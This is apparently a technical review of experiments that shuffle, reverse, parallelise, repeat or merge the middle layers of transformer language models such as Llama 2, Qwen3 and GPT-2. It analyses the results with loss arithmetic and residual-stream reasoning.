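Calvo González and colleagues tested every contiguous stretch of two or more layers in Llama 2 7B, not just centred ones. The model has 32 layers, so there are 496 such stretches. For each stretch, they shuffled the layers inside it and measured perplexity on ordinary text, which responds to smaller changes than multiple-choice accuracy does. They changed the order at every pass, so each score averages over many more than ten orders.

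The resulting map has large regions in which shuffling raises perplexity only moderately. In their main example, shuffling the stretch from layer 15 to layer 25, which they count as ten layers, raised perplexity from 6.2 to 9.1. A second map, for skipping, has far fewer stretches that the model can do without before perplexity climbs. Shuffling therefore works better than skipping on ordinary text as well as on benchmarks.

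Calvo González and colleagues describe the effect of shuffling as "little impact". The size of the change in loss gives a better idea of what that means:

ln(9.1) − ln(6.2) = 2.21 − 1.82 ≈ 0.38 nats per token.

A nat is the unit of loss computed with natural logarithms. The geometric mean, over all tokens, of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token falls from about 16% to 11%.

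Shuffling ten layers of Llama 2 7B leaves a model that still works but is clearly worse. The increase in loss is small compared with a real breakdown, such as the rise of about 5 nats that Zou and colleagues caused by giving layer 2 of LLaMA-7B an outdated input. But it is large compared with the improvement from training a bigger model. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2025) reports a loss on held-out text of 2.18 for a conventional model with 360 million parameters trained on 200 billion tokens, and 1.96 for one with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 400 billion tokens. Shuffling raises the loss by about 1.7 times that difference of 0.22 nats. The comparison is rough because the models and the text differ, but a developer would not consider an increase of that size minor.

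An average also doesn't show how the increase in loss is spread across tokens. The loss might rise by about 0.38 nats on every token, or by 3.8 nats on one token in ten and not at all on the rest. A rise of 3.8 nats would make the correct token about 45 times less likely. The second pattern would fit the sparse but strong dependences between layers that Csordás and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 70B.

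Calvo González and colleagues argue that the result goes against the common belief that models build a deep hierarchy, in which later layers combine earlier features into more complex ones. They interpret it as several layers working at the same level of abstraction. The result does limit how strict a hierarchy can be within the ten shuffled layers, since a random order would ruin the model if each layer needed the output of the one before it. But shuffling still raises the loss by 0.38 nats, so the model relies on the order to some extent. Shuffling also leaves the broad sequence intact, because the ten layers still run after the first 14 and before the final ones.

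A small loss in performance from shuffling does not show that the layers work at the same level, since layers with unrelated functions can also commute. Lad and colleagues swapped neighbouring layers and concluded, more cautiously, that some of the model's operations commute, and that confirming this needs more experiments.

### Tests on newer models

Tests on language models newer than Llama 2, which dates from 2023, rearrange fewer layers or different patterns of layers. The smallest reordering, swapping two neighbouring middle layers, does little harm. Lad and colleagues found that it harms GPT-2 and Pythia less than deleting a layer does, and the least disruptive such swap that Garcia measured in Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model, changed the next-token distribution by a KL divergence of only 0.001.

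Kapl and colleagues tested larger rearrangements on the 24-layer, 1.7-billion-parameter model mentioned above. They swapped blocks of one, two, four or eight consecutive layers, keeping the order within each block, and measured accuracy on LAMBADA and on a synthetic reasoning task that involves assigning values to variables. Swapping single layers made little difference except at the input end. Accuracy fell quickly as the blocks grew, and swapping the middle blocks of eight layers reduced it to chance. Models whose depth they increased during training tolerated these swaps much better.

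Block swaps are useful because they separate the two explanations for the harm that reversal does. If the two blocks of eight lie next to each other, the swap rearranges 16 layers:

| New order of 16 layers | Pairs inverted, of 120 | Average distance a layer moves |
|---|---|---|
| Random (on average) | 60 | 5.3 places |
| Two blocks of eight swapped | 64 | 8 places |
| Reversed | 120 | 8 places |

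The block swap is about as disruptive as a random order when measured by the number of inverted pairs, and as disruptive as a reversal when measured by the distance layers move. If performance depends on the number of inverted pairs, the swap should hurt it about as much as a random order of the same 16 layers, and if it depends on distance, the swap should hurt it more. Kapl and colleagues did not test a random order or a reversal of all 16 layers, so the collapse to guessing they observed doesn't show which measure is the better predictor. It does show that a model can fail when large blocks are out of place, even if the layers within each block stay in order.

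They also reversed groups of four consecutive layers. This did comparatively little harm to the conventional model in its later layers, which is consistent with Csordás and colleagues' finding that updates are smaller in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B. Kapl and colleagues connect this result to the idea that late layers refine an existing prediction and so depend less on each other's order.

The most recent test, on a transformer that is not a language model, gives a different ranking. *When Does Depth Help?* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied TabPFN-3, which reads a table of labelled examples and predicts the labels of new rows without further training. With the weights frozen, shuffling the layers reduced accuracy from 0.806 to 0.650, and reversing them reduced it to 0.682. Reversal was therefore slightly less harmful than shuffling, although it inverts more pairs of layers and moves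 layers further. These accuracies are not corrected for chance, so guessing would account for part of what remains.

Gong and colleagues found that the model's internal representations change little through the middle layers and a great deal near the output. A simple count of inverted pairs is therefore unreliable. Sun and colleagues found that random order works better than reversal in Llama 2, but Gong and colleagues' result means that this does not hold for every transformer.

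## Running a stretch of middle layers in parallel

If shuffled layers are still useful, some of them may not need one another's output. To test this, Sun and colleagues took centred stretches of layers in Llama2-7B and BERT-Large, as in their reordering experiments, and gave every layer in a stretch the same input from the early layers. They then averaged the layers' outputs and passed the average to the layers after the stretch.

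In both models, performance declined gradually as the stretch widened, except on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, where Llama 2's score fell steeply. In one example, the parallel model set up the right multiplications but got the answers wrong. Running the layers in parallel and averaging their outputs worked better than skipping them, but Sun and colleagues found that it "curiously does worse" than running them in reverse.

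If cross-terms were all that mattered, parallel execution should have done less damage than reversal, because it only drops the cross-terms that reversal inverts. Something else must have made parallel execution worse, most likely the averaging.

### What averaging does to the updates

Averaging the outputs of a stretch of M layers leaves x whole and shrinks every update to 1/M of its size:

(1/M) Σ [x + fᵢ(x)] = x + (1/M) Σ fᵢ(x).

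Averaging the full outputs gives the same result as averaging the updates and then adding x. Sun and colleagues write that they sent the layers' "averaged result" to the rest of the model, and the diagram in their AAAI version labels the merging step "Avg". They also note that running a single layer in parallel leaves the full model unchanged, which agrees with the formula for M = 1.

Skipping, averaging and summing all follow one formula, x + s Σ fᵢ(x), where s is the share of the summed updates that reaches the stream. The value of s is 0 for skipping, 1 for summing and 1/M for averaging over M layers, which is 10% for ten layers and 4% for 25. By this measure, averaging is much closer to skipping than to summing, so it should perform only somewhat better than skipping.

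### Feeding the average back in

Sun and colleagues tried an extension they call looped parallel, which feeds the averaged output back into the same parallel layers for three passes in total. Their reason came from the painter analogy, in which a painter who specializes in wheels may add nothing until someone has painted a car. A layer may likewise contribute only when its input contains what it responds to. If so, a second pass should bring out contributions missing from the first.

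Three passes scored clearly better than one in both Llama 2 and BERT, except when the stretch was a single layer, where looping runs that layer three times. Looping three times did the least damage of any change in the study, slightly less than random order. Sun and colleagues then varied the number of passes in Llama 2 from 1 to 28. The best number of passes grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers in the stretch, except in stretches of 29 and 31 layers, which cover nearly the whole model.

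The formula for averaging predicts much of this without any appeal to layers waiting for one another. What follows is an inference from the formula, not an argument that the paper makes. One pass adds (1/M) Σ fᵢ(x) to the stream. If the layers' updates hardly change between passes, the second pass adds nearly the same vector again, and after K passes the stream is approximately

x + (K/M) Σ fᵢ(x).

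Looping therefore restores about K/M of the full sum, and it takes M passes to restore all of it.

| Layers in the stretch | Share written in one pass | Share written in three passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 300% |
| 3 | 33% | 100% |
| 5 | 20% | 60% |
| 11 | 9% | 27% |
| 21 | 5% | 14% |

With a single layer, three passes produce an update three times too large, which matches the exception that Sun and colleagues report. With more layers, the formula implies that the best number of passes should be about M, so it should grow in proportion to M, as they found. Their description, "roughly linearly proportional", would also fit a smaller slope. The two widest stretches include layers near the ends of the network, where updates are large and the approximation fails, so it is not surprising that they depart from the pattern.

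Extending the approximation to M passes gives the weight of each cross-term. In each later pass, layer j reads a stream that already contains 1/M of layer i's update from every earlier pass. K passes contain K(K−1)/2 pairs of an earlier and a later pass, and each pair contributes 1/M² of the cross-term J_j fᵢ. With K = M, every cross-term has weight (M−1)/(2M), or 0.45 for ten layers, regardless of the layers' original order. A random order includes each cross-term half the time, so looping M times comes close to the average result of all possible orders, plus a small extra term in which each layer responds to its own earlier update.

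The two-layer example with e = 0.1 shows this. The normal order gives (1.1, 1.11) and the swapped order gives (1.11, 1.1), so their average is (1.105, 1.105). One averaged pass gives (1.05, 1.05), and a second gives (1.1025, 1.1025), which is slightly closer to the correct output than the (1.1, 1.1) from summed parallel execution.

Looping this many times would defeat the purpose of running layers in parallel. Each pass needs the output of the previous one, so M passes through M layers take as many sequential steps as the original model and M times as much computation. Three passes are a compromise that, for a stretch of 15 layers in Llama 2 7B, reduces the effective depth from 32 to 20, compared with 18 for a single pass.

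### Do some layers wait for others?

In the painter analogy, wheels added only after the car correspond to a cross-term. Sun and colleagues' explanation and the shrinking of the updates both predict that looping helps, and both can also explain why wider stretches need more passes, since a wider stretch may contain longer chains of layers that depend on each other. The improvement from looping therefore doesn't favour either explanation.

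This explanation is less convincing for wide stretches. In a stretch of 11 layers, a layer on its third and last pass has received only two elevenths of what each other layer in the stretch would normally have written. A very sensitive layer might respond to so weak a signal, as the later head of an induction pair might, but a layer that needs the full signal would not.

In an appendix, Sun and colleagues also tested looping separately from averaging. They repeated layers of Llama 2 two or three times to see whether the extra passes could improve on the ordinary model, but the scores stayed below the baseline. The formula predicts this if the repeated layers wrote their updates at full size each time, because the stream then receives two or three times the usual amount. Extra passes seem to help only when averaging has left the stream short of updates.

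The BERT results are harder to interpret. Looped parallel sometimes scored higher than the intact BERT, even when Sun and colleagues froze the model's weights and trained only the output layer. The new output layer can adapt to whatever the rearranged network produces, so a higher score doesn't mean that looping reproduced the original computation. The K/M estimate is also approximate for BERT, which is a post-norm model.

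An informal replication on image generators gave mixed results. *Extending Transformer layers as Painters to DiT's* (2024), a community article on Hugging Face, applies the same rearrangements to Flux, SD3 and AuraFlow, three text-to-image diffusion models built from transformer layers. In Flux, running the middle layers in parallel and averaging their outputs destroyed the image. Looping restored much of it for the layers that process text and image in separate streams, but not for the layers that process them together. In SD3, looping was only slightly better than a single pass. The article compares images from five prompts by eye and reports no scores.

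The article also ranks skipping as the least harmful change and calls this consistent with the original study, although Sun and colleagues found skipping worse than running the layers in parallel and averaging their outputs. The formula makes the Flux result puzzling too, because averaging many layers in parallel leaves the stream nearly where skipping them would, so an image that survives one should usually survive the other. The most likely explanation is that the skipping tests removed fewer layers than the parallel tests covered.

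### Adding the updates in full

Calvo González and colleagues ran layers in parallel and added their updates at full size, so a stretch of layers with input x outputs x + Σ fᵢ(x). Since Llama 2 7B had tolerated shuffling, they reasoned that the cross-terms between layers might be small enough to drop.

Calvo González and colleagues took the stretches they had shuffled and ran them in parallel, and the maps of perplexity for the two experiments looked similar. In their example, running layers 17 to 27 in parallel raised perplexity from 6.2 to 9.3. They count this stretch as ten layers, which now run in one step, so the effective depth falls from 32 to 23.

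The loss increases by ln(9.3/6.2) ≈ 0.41 nats per token, compared with 0.38 in the shuffling example. This fits the near tie expected from counting cross-terms, assuming the terms point in unrelated directions. The comparison is inexact, though, because the parallel example covers layers 17 to 27 and the shuffling example covers layers 15 to 25.

Both stretches also lie mostly in the second half of the network, where layers should be easiest to rearrange. Running the middle ten layers of Llama 2 7B in parallel, from about layer 12 to layer 21, would probably do more damage.

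Unlike averaging, summing repeats a correction when several layers would each make it. Suppose two layers both respond to the same feature in the stream by erasing it. In the normal order, the first layer erases the feature and the second has nothing left to erase. When the layers run in parallel and their outputs are summed, the feature is subtracted twice, which leaves its negative behind. Averaging subtracts it once. The moderate rise in perplexity for layers 17 to 27 suggests that duplicated corrections, or at least large ones, are not common there, but they could matter elsewhere in the model.

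### Why the two studies rank parallel execution differently

In the first study, parallel execution is worse than reversal, which is worse than random order. In the second, parallel execution is about as good as random order. A rough calculation shows that averaging alone could produce this difference. The calculation assumes a stretch of ten layers whose updates all have length 1 and point in unrelated directions, with every cross-term a tenth as long and also in an unrelated direction. The table gives the distance between each rearranged output and the normal one, ignoring chains of three or more layers.

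| Rearrangement of ten layers | Distance from the normal output |
|---|---|
| Skipped | 3.2 |
| Averaged parallel, one pass | 2.9 |
| Averaged parallel, three passes | 2.3 |
| Reversed | 0.95 |
| Random order | 0.67 |
| Summed parallel | 0.67 |
| Averaged parallel, ten passes | 0.50 |

Skipping the layers does worst, then one averaged pass, then reversal, then random order. Sun and colleagues found the same ranking for these four. Summed parallel ties with random order, and Calvo González and colleagues also found a rough tie. The exact length of the cross-terms is not critical. One averaged pass does worse than reversal as long as the cross-terms are shorter than about 0.42 of an update, and summed parallel does better than reversal at any length.

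The calculation wrongly puts three-pass looping well behind running the layers in reversed or random order. Sun and colleagues found that three passes did better than everything else. This result makes sense for a stretch of three layers, where three passes add the full sum of the layers' updates. In a stretch of 15 layers, three passes add only a fifth of that sum, while running the layers in random order adds every update at full size.

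One possible reason is that errors of equal length are not equally harmful. Shrinking the updates leaves the stream between its state at the start of the stretch and its state at the end, which may resemble the states that later layers normally receive. Layers that run in the wrong order might push it into a state that never arose in training. It could then be best to write less than the full sum, especially in wide stretches. For example, if the summed updates contained an error as long as the correct movement and perpendicular to it, writing half of the sum would leave a smaller error than writing all or none of it. Nobody has checked whether the updates of real layers behave this way.

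Besides averaging, the two studies differed in which stretches of layers they rearranged and how they measured performance. Median benchmark scores could rank the same rearrangements differently from perplexity. Calvo González and colleagues did not test reversal, so their results cannot show whether summed parallel execution works better.

Neither study ran both forms of parallel execution. A direct test would use one frozen model, one set of stretches and both kinds of measure, and would vary the share written separately from the number of passes. Each pass would apply

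x ← x + (s/K) Σ fᵢ(x),

where K is the number of passes and s is the approximate share of the summed updates written in total. With one pass, s = 1/M gives the averaged version and s = 1 gives the summed version. Three-pass looping corresponds to K = 3 and s = 3/M.

If a single pass with s = 1 beat reversed order and did as well as random order on the same layers, averaging would explain the different rankings. If a single pass worked best with s well below 1, layers reading the same early input would be producing updates that partly duplicate or conflict with one another, and some shrinking would be useful. The same test could also check the painter explanation. Increasing K while holding s at 1 lets the layers read more of each other's output but keeps the total written about the same, so any improvement would come from layers responding to one another. Looping an averaged output cannot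 show this, because each extra pass also writes more to the stream.

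## Replacing many middle layers with one layer repeated

Single-layer repetition, which replaces a stretch of middle layers with copies of its centre layer (layer 16 in Llama2-7B, layer 12 in BERT-Large), did the most damage of anything Sun and colleagues tried. Scores fell quickly as the stretch widened and soon reached the level of guessing. Deleting the same layers did much less harm, and looping over a stretch of averaged layers did the least of all.

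Sun and colleagues concluded that the middle layers are not redundant. Overwriting them all with one middle layer harmed the model, which shows that they don't all compute the same function, since overwriting identical layers would change nothing. But the harm doesn't show how different the layers are. Running one layer many times also pushes the residual stream repeatedly in one direction, which can turn a modest difference between layers into a large error.

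### Why repetition can be worse than deletion

Sun and colleagues looked for the cause in the residual stream of Llama2-7B, using a short stretch of layers starting at layer 13. When they deleted the stretch, the cosine similarities between the stream's states at different depths followed the same pattern as in the intact model. When they replaced it with copies of the centre layer, the states drifted apart, and their variance grew sharply in the last two layers. They conclude that repetition pushes the stream out of the representation space that the middle layers share. The last two layers were outside the repeated stretch and kept their own weights, so the jump in variance probably comes from how they process an unfamiliar input.

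A rough calculation shows how much of the harm could come just from repeated updates piling up. Suppose a stretch has 11 layers whose updates all have length 1 and the same pairwise cosine similarity, and the centre layer writes the same update each time it runs. The table gives the distance between the altered stream and the normal one, ignoring the cross-terms.

| Similarity between updates | Error from deleting the stretch | Error from repeating the centre layer |
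|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 10.5 |
| 0.25 | 6.2 | 9.1 |
| 0.5 | 8.1 | 7.4 |
| 0.75 | 9.7 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 11 | 0 |

Repetition is worse than deletion whenever the similarity is below 0.45, and the threshold approaches 0.5 for longer stretches. The Llama 2 result is therefore consistent with layers whose updates overlap considerably or not at all. If an unfamiliar residual stream harms the later layers more than an incomplete one, the layers could be even more alike than the threshold suggests. This difference in harm may also explain why looping did so well.

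The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that the layer writes the same update each time. A layer that erases a feature would have nothing left to erase on its second run, so its updates would shrink, while a layer that adds a feature may keep adding it, so the feature makes up a growing share of its input. The drift that Sun and colleagues found suggests that layer 16 behaves more like a layer that adds a feature.

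Shrinking each copy's update would show whether the harm comes from overfilling the residual stream or from losing the work of the other layers. If M copies each wrote 1/M of their usual update, the stream would receive about one update in total, and the remaining harm would come from the missing work. Sun and colleagues did not run this control. They did run layers of Llama 2 two or three times each, but that test can't separate the two explanations either, because the extra passes also overfilled the stream.

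### Replacement distance and interchange distance

Overwriting a single layer at a time avoids most of the piling up. Garcia, an independent researcher and the only author of *No Free Swap*, measures this replacement distance for pairs of layers and compares it with their interchange distance. Written out, the two are

d_repl(i, j) = max( E KL(p ‖ p_{i←j}), E KL(p ‖ p_{j←i}) )

d_int(i, j) = E KL(p ‖ p_{i↔j}).

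Here p is the intact model's next-token distribution, and E is the average over a set of prompts. The arrow i←j means that layer i runs with the weights of layer j, and i↔j means that the two layers trade places. Either layer in a pair can replace the other, and Garcia uses the direction that gives the larger distance. Averaging the two directions would lower the typical distance in Qwen3-8B by about a third but hardly change the ranking of the pairs.

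If two neighbouring layers make small updates A and B, replacing one with the other should do more harm than swapping them. Replacing the first layer with a copy of the second causes an error of about B(x) − A(x), while swapping them causes the smaller error J_B A(x) − J_A B(x) derived earlier. Halving both updates halves the replacement error and quarters the swapping error, which is why a model can tolerate shuffled layers but fail when one layer is repeated.

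This advantage shrinks as the layers get farther apart. Exchanging two layers that are k places apart reverses the order of 2k − 1 pairs of layers, since each of the two also moves past every layer between them, while replacement always alters one layer. Garcia states that interchange distance never exceeded replacement distance in any pair tested, but an appendix to the same preprint contradicts this. In two 16-layer models that Garcia trained for comparison, interchange was typically more harmful than replacement for layers three or four places apart.

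### All 276 pairs of GPT-2 Medium

Garcia measured the replacement distance for all 276 pairs of GPT-2 Medium's 24 layers, using 100 prompts of 128 tokens each. Eighteen pairs had distances below 0.05, which Garcia calls strongly similar, and 98 had distances below 0.10. Nine of the ten closest pairs are within layers 4 to 8 (counting from 0), which are part of a wider group of similar layers from 3 to 12. For the closest neighbours in this model, interchange gives about the same distance as replacement.

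Layers 4 and 5, the closest pair, allow a direct, small-scale test of repetition. The table shows the rise in perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, from a baseline of 19.19.

| Change to GPT-2 Medium | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Delete layer 5 | 5.1% |
| Overwrite layer 5 with a copy of layer 4 | 6.6% |
| Delete layer 4 | 5.6% |
| Overwrite layer 4 with a copy of layer 5 | 5.5% |
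| Delete layers 5 and 15 | 11.8% |
| Overwrite layers 5 and 15 with copies of 4 and 14 | 14.9% |

Garcia concludes that repeating a layer is slightly worse than deleting its neighbour. That holds for layer 5, but for layer 4 the two changes are equally harmful. Replacing a layer with even the most similar layer in the model is therefore no better than deleting it. By the arithmetic above, the two changes are equally harmful when the updates of the original layer and its replacement have a cosine similarity of about 0.5, so the updates of layers 4 and 5 may be about that similar, which is far from identical.

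Some of the GPT-2 figures are unreliable. Garcia reports a distance between layers 4 and 5 of 0.036 when taking the worse direction and 0.001 when averaging the two directions. The average of two positive numbers cannot be less than half of the larger one, so at least one of these figures is wrong or measures something else. Which pair is closest also depends on the text. On 500 passages from WikiText-2, it was layers 1 and 2.

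### Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B

In Qwen3-8B the two tests give very different results. Garcia measured 102 pairs of layers no more than three places apart. The lowest replacement distance was 0.171, for layers 15 and 17, while 18 pairs had an interchange distance below 0.10. The lowest interchange distance was 0.056, for layers 25 and 26, but overwriting one of those layers with the other gives a distance of 0.334, six times as large. In Llama-3.1-8B both distances are small. Of its 31 neighbouring pairs, 27 have a replacement distance below 0.05, and the lowest is 0.005, for layers 11 and 12.

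Garcia then used each distance to choose layers to delete. The table gives the rise in perplexity on WikiText-2, with the deleted layers in brackets. The random choice is a single draw.

| Model and number deleted | Chosen by interchange | Chosen by replacement | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 1 | 2.5% (17) | 11.2% (32) | 6.6% (10) |
| Qwen3-8B, 3 | 10.2% (15, 17, 20) | 48.1% (28, 31, 32) | 17.2% (10, 20, 25) |
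| Qwen3-8B, 5 | 45.4% (15, 17–20) | 116.5% (25, 28, 30–32) | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 1 | 9.2% (25) | 9.2% (11) | 20.2% (3) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 3 | 40.3% (24–26) | 39.1% (9–11) | 40.4% (14, 19, 22) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 5 | 85.0% (22–26) | 84.7% (7–11) | 142.1% (3, 6, 16, 19, 29) |

The preprint's main claim is that the choice of test matters, since deleting three layers chosen by the replacement test did 4.7 times as much damage to Qwen as deleting three chosen by the interchange test. On Llama, the two tests picked different layers, but deleting them did the same amount of damage.

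The Qwen comparison has a serious weakness because the deletions don't match Garcia's written procedure. That procedure scores each layer by the distance to its closest partner and deletes the lowest-scoring layers first. Going by the published distances, replacement should have started with layer 15 or 17 but started with 32, and interchange should have started with layer 25 or 26 but started with 17. On Llama, the deleted layers do match the distances. The Qwen interchange figures for three and five layers also come from a variant that picks only from layers 15 to 21. With a variant that spread the deletions out, the degradation for three layers was 15.3%, still much better than replacement's 48.1%.

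Garcia also found that, across neighbouring pairs in Qwen3-8B, replacement distance predicted the damage from a single deletion better than interchange distance did, with rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.62 respectively. This result conflicts with the claim that interchange distance is the safer guide to deletion, so that claim is less well supported than the large gap between the two distances in Qwen.

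Llama's small replacement distances are more relevant to the result of Sun and colleagues. Deleting layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B raises the loss by about 0.09 nats, while replacing the weights of either layer 11 or layer 12 with the other's changes the output by only 0.005 nats of KL divergence. The two figures were measured on different texts, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the two layers make similar updates. If Llama 2 resembles Llama 3.1 in this respect, replacing one layer with its neighbour does little harm, and the collapse comes from replacing a long run of layers with a single one. Differences between distant layers and the accumulation of one repeated update could both contribute to the collapse.

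### The gap during training and the Jacobian measurements

EleutherAI published copies of its Pythia models saved at intervals during training, so Garcia could track the two distances as the models trained. Averaged over pairs of neighbouring layers, the difference between replacement and interchange distance rose from 0.035 in the untrained Pythia-410M to 0.263 at the end of training. In Pythia-1.4B it rose from 0.034 to 0.403, though not steadily. A few pairs account for much of this increase. In the finished Pythia-1.4B, the median difference is only 0.067, and the largest is 2.36.

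Garcia interprets the growth as layers specializing during training, so that neighbours can still be swapped but can no longer replace one another. Part of the growth is unavoidable, because an untrained model makes nearly random predictions whatever its layers do, so both distances and their difference start close to zero. The ratio of the two distances avoids this problem, and by that measure they became more similar in 24-layer models that Garcia trained. Interchange distance rose from about 0.4 of replacement distance early in training to between 0.7 and 0.8 later. These models were small and trained briefly, so they don't refute the Pythia result, but they make it less certain that longer training makes the results of the two tests diverge.

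Garcia also considered whether the gap comes from rotary position encoding, which marks each token's position by rotating the vectors attention uses. Pythia and Qwen use this method and GPT-2 does not. Switching the rotation off in Qwen3-8B badly damaged the model, but the gap remained, so rotation is an unlikely cause.

To explain why the gap varies between models, Garcia estimated the norm of each layer's Jacobian, which is the largest factor by which the layer's update can magnify a small change in its input. In GPT-2 Medium, the average norm was 17.7 at the first layer and 1.8 at the second, then fell gradually to 0.75 at layer 20 before rising to 2.2 at the last layer. The decline fits the earlier point that later layers are less sensitive because the stream grows. In Pythia-410M, the average norm instead stayed between 1.05 and 1.5 in layers 6 to 12, then climbed, with some dips, to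 12.3 at the last layer.

An error introduced in the middle of Pythia can therefore grow as it passes through later layers, whereas in GPT-2 it would tend to fade. This could explain why replacement does so much more damage in Pythia. It cannot alone explain the gap between the replacement and interchange tests, since an interchange error passes through the same late layers. Garcia acknowledges that the interchange error must also start out small, because its cross-terms nearly cancel. The measurements cover ten prompts and are upper limits on this growth, and a real error rarely points in the direction that a layer magnifies most.

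### Frozen models that run a block twice

In several reports from 2026, repeating middle layers of frozen models did no harm or even helped. This seems to contradict the harm that Sun and colleagues found, but these changes are much milder, because every layer still runs at least once and only a few run a second time.

Westerhoff and colleagues found that running layers 18 to 22 of Qwen3-8B a second time raised its accuracy on questions from six subject areas of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They were following up a blog post in which Ng had reported a similar gain. They tested all 666 contiguous blocks of the model's 36 layers on the same questions, so the best block would probably beat the baseline by luck even if repetition did nothing. The gain therefore needs checking on new questions.

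Westerhoff and colleagues also reproduced a method by Li and colleagues that searches for a separate sequence of skipped and repeated blocks for each question. Repeating blocks corrected more wrong answers than skipping them, and harder questions needed more repeats. But the search uses the answer key to decide which sequence to keep, so it can succeed by trying enough sequences. A usable method must choose the sequence without the key. Westerhoff and colleagues trained a small network to do that, with a prompt that already fixed the answer format, and its first choice on all six models was the ordinary order of layers. They traced the gains that Li and colleagues had reported from such a network to corrections to answer format.

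In *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) ran each contiguous block of layers in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, three times. Accuracy on Winogrande fell below the normal score for every block, and nearly to chance for some. They then blended the stream after each extra pass with the stream from the normal run. When the two streams are weighted equally, the first extra pass contributes half of its usual update.

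Blending removed most of the harm, but the gains were small. Most were well under one percentage point, and the largest was 1.4 points, on GSM8K with Gemma 2 2B, where each score has a margin of error of 1.2 points. Llama 3 8B got worse on three of five benchmarks when Lys and colleagues used equal weights. They call the gains "modest but consistent" for Gemma, and comparing the same questions with and without looping might confirm some of them. However, random noise of the same size as the extra update lowered accuracy by at most 0.8 points, so the blended version barely disturbs the model. The result mainly supports the idea that overshooting causes much of the harm from repetition.

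*Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes building a deeper model by duplicating some layers of a model with 8 billion parameters. The developers chose layers with high cosine similarity, assuming that such layers preserve their input. These layers make small updates, so a second copy can't overshoot by much. The deeper model scored about as well as the original at first and improved only with further training.

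### Models that learn to repeat

One set of weights can work well at many depths if it is trained to do so. ALBERT, a 2020 relative of BERT, uses the same weights for all its layers, and the Universal Transformer of 2019 applies the same block repeatedly. Each training update to the shared weights reflects their effect at all depths, so the layer learns to do useful work on the stream at both early and late depths. In Llama 2, each layer has its own weights, so layer 16 was trained only on the output of layer 15.

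Recent models repeat a whole stack of layers. *Parallel Loop Transformer for Efficient Test-Time Computation Scaling* (2025), from ByteDance, compares an ordinary language model with one trained to run its stack twice. Looping raised the average score over ten benchmarks from 34.7 to 39.7 without adding parameters. It also doubled the computation and nearly doubled the time per token, from 4.8 to 9.4 milliseconds. A modified version, which runs one token's second loop at the same time as the next token's first, kept the gain in score and took 4.9 milliseconds per token.

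Repeating layers can cause problems even in models trained to do it. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *InfuseLoop*, report that models of the ByteDance type have sudden jumps in training loss with as few as four loops, and they cite earlier work in which quality fell beyond two. Their own version trains stably with eight loops and reaches a perplexity 10.5% to 37.3% lower than models without loops, partly because it gives each loop access to more of the intermediate results and partly because it scales down each layer's update according to the number of loops. The scaling limits how much the updates build up, whereas nothing limits this in a frozen Llama 2.

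## Merging the weights of adjacent layers

Two layers that can replace each other, as layers 11 and 12 of Llama-3.1-8B nearly can, look like good candidates for merging into one. A merged model is both smaller and faster, whereas a model that runs layers in parallel still holds every weight in memory. In *LaCo*, Yang, Cao and Zhao (2024) merged the 40 layers of Llama 2 13B into 30, which cut memory use from 25.9 to 19.4 gigabytes and raised speed from 30 to 39 tokens per second. But deleting ten layers saves as much memory and time, so merging is worthwhile only if the merged model works better than one with the same number of layers deleted.

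### Averaging weights and averaging outputs

A layer with averaged weights need not compute the average of two layers' outputs, as a small MLP shows. Each hidden unit of an MLP takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a simple nonlinear function, and adds multiples of the result to the stream. Suppose the function replaces negative values with zero, and the stream has two coordinates, a and b. One hidden unit reads a and writes to the second coordinate, and the other reads b and writes to the first, so the update is (max(b, 0), max(a, 0)).

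MLP A stores the two units in that order, and MLP B stores them in the opposite order. Each row of W_in holds one unit's input weights, and each column of W_out holds one unit's output weights. Semicolons separate rows.

| | W_in | W_out |
|---|---|---|
| MLP A | [1 0; 0 1] | [0 1; 1 0] |
| MLP B | [0 1; 1 0] | [1 0; 0 1] |
| Averaged weights | [½ ½; ½ ½] | [½ ½; ½ ½] |

A and B compute the same function, so averaging their outputs changes nothing. With averaged weights, both units compute max((a + b)/2, 0), and together they add that value to both coordinates.

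| Input (a, b) | Update of A, of B, and of their averaged outputs | Update with averaged weights |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (½, ½) |
| (1, −1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |

### Permutation symmetry

The example works because the order of an MLP's hidden units has no effect on what the MLP computes. Lamaakal (2026), in *Motion-Compensated Weight Compression*, writes this permutation symmetry as an identity:

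W_out P⁻¹ φ(P W_in x) = W_out φ(W_in x),

where P is a matrix that reorders the hidden units and φ is the nonlinear function, which acts on each unit separately. Each MLP in Llama 2 7B has 11,008 hidden units, and the number of ways to order them has nearly 40,000 digits. The attention heads of a layer can trade places in the same way.

All layers share the residual stream's coordinates, so these cannot be permuted in one layer alone. *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (Verma and Elbayad, 2024) shows that hidden units and heads can be permuted separately in each layer. Hidden unit 17 of one layer therefore has no particular connection to hidden unit 17 of another.

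Verma and Elbayad note that averaging the weights of several fine-tuned copies of one model can work very well. This is probably because the copies start from the same weights, so their hidden units still correspond. The layers of a transformer, however, normally start from different random values, and nothing in training lines up their units.

### Merging a stretch of Llama 2 7B

A simplified calculation shows how little of a long stretch survives averaging. Suppose each layer is a linear MLP with the update VᵢUᵢx, where Uᵢ holds the reading weights and Vᵢ the writing weights. Averaging both over M layers gives

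(1/M²) Σᵢ Σⱼ VᵢUⱼx.

Only M of these M² terms pair a layer's reading weights with its own writing weights, so each layer's real update shrinks to 1/M² of its size. For ten layers that is 1%, compared with 10% when the layers run in parallel and their updates are averaged. The other 90 terms are mismatched pairs. If all 100 terms point in unrelated directions, the merged layer's whole update is about a tenth as long as one ordinary update, and the model should behave much as if the ten layers had been removed.

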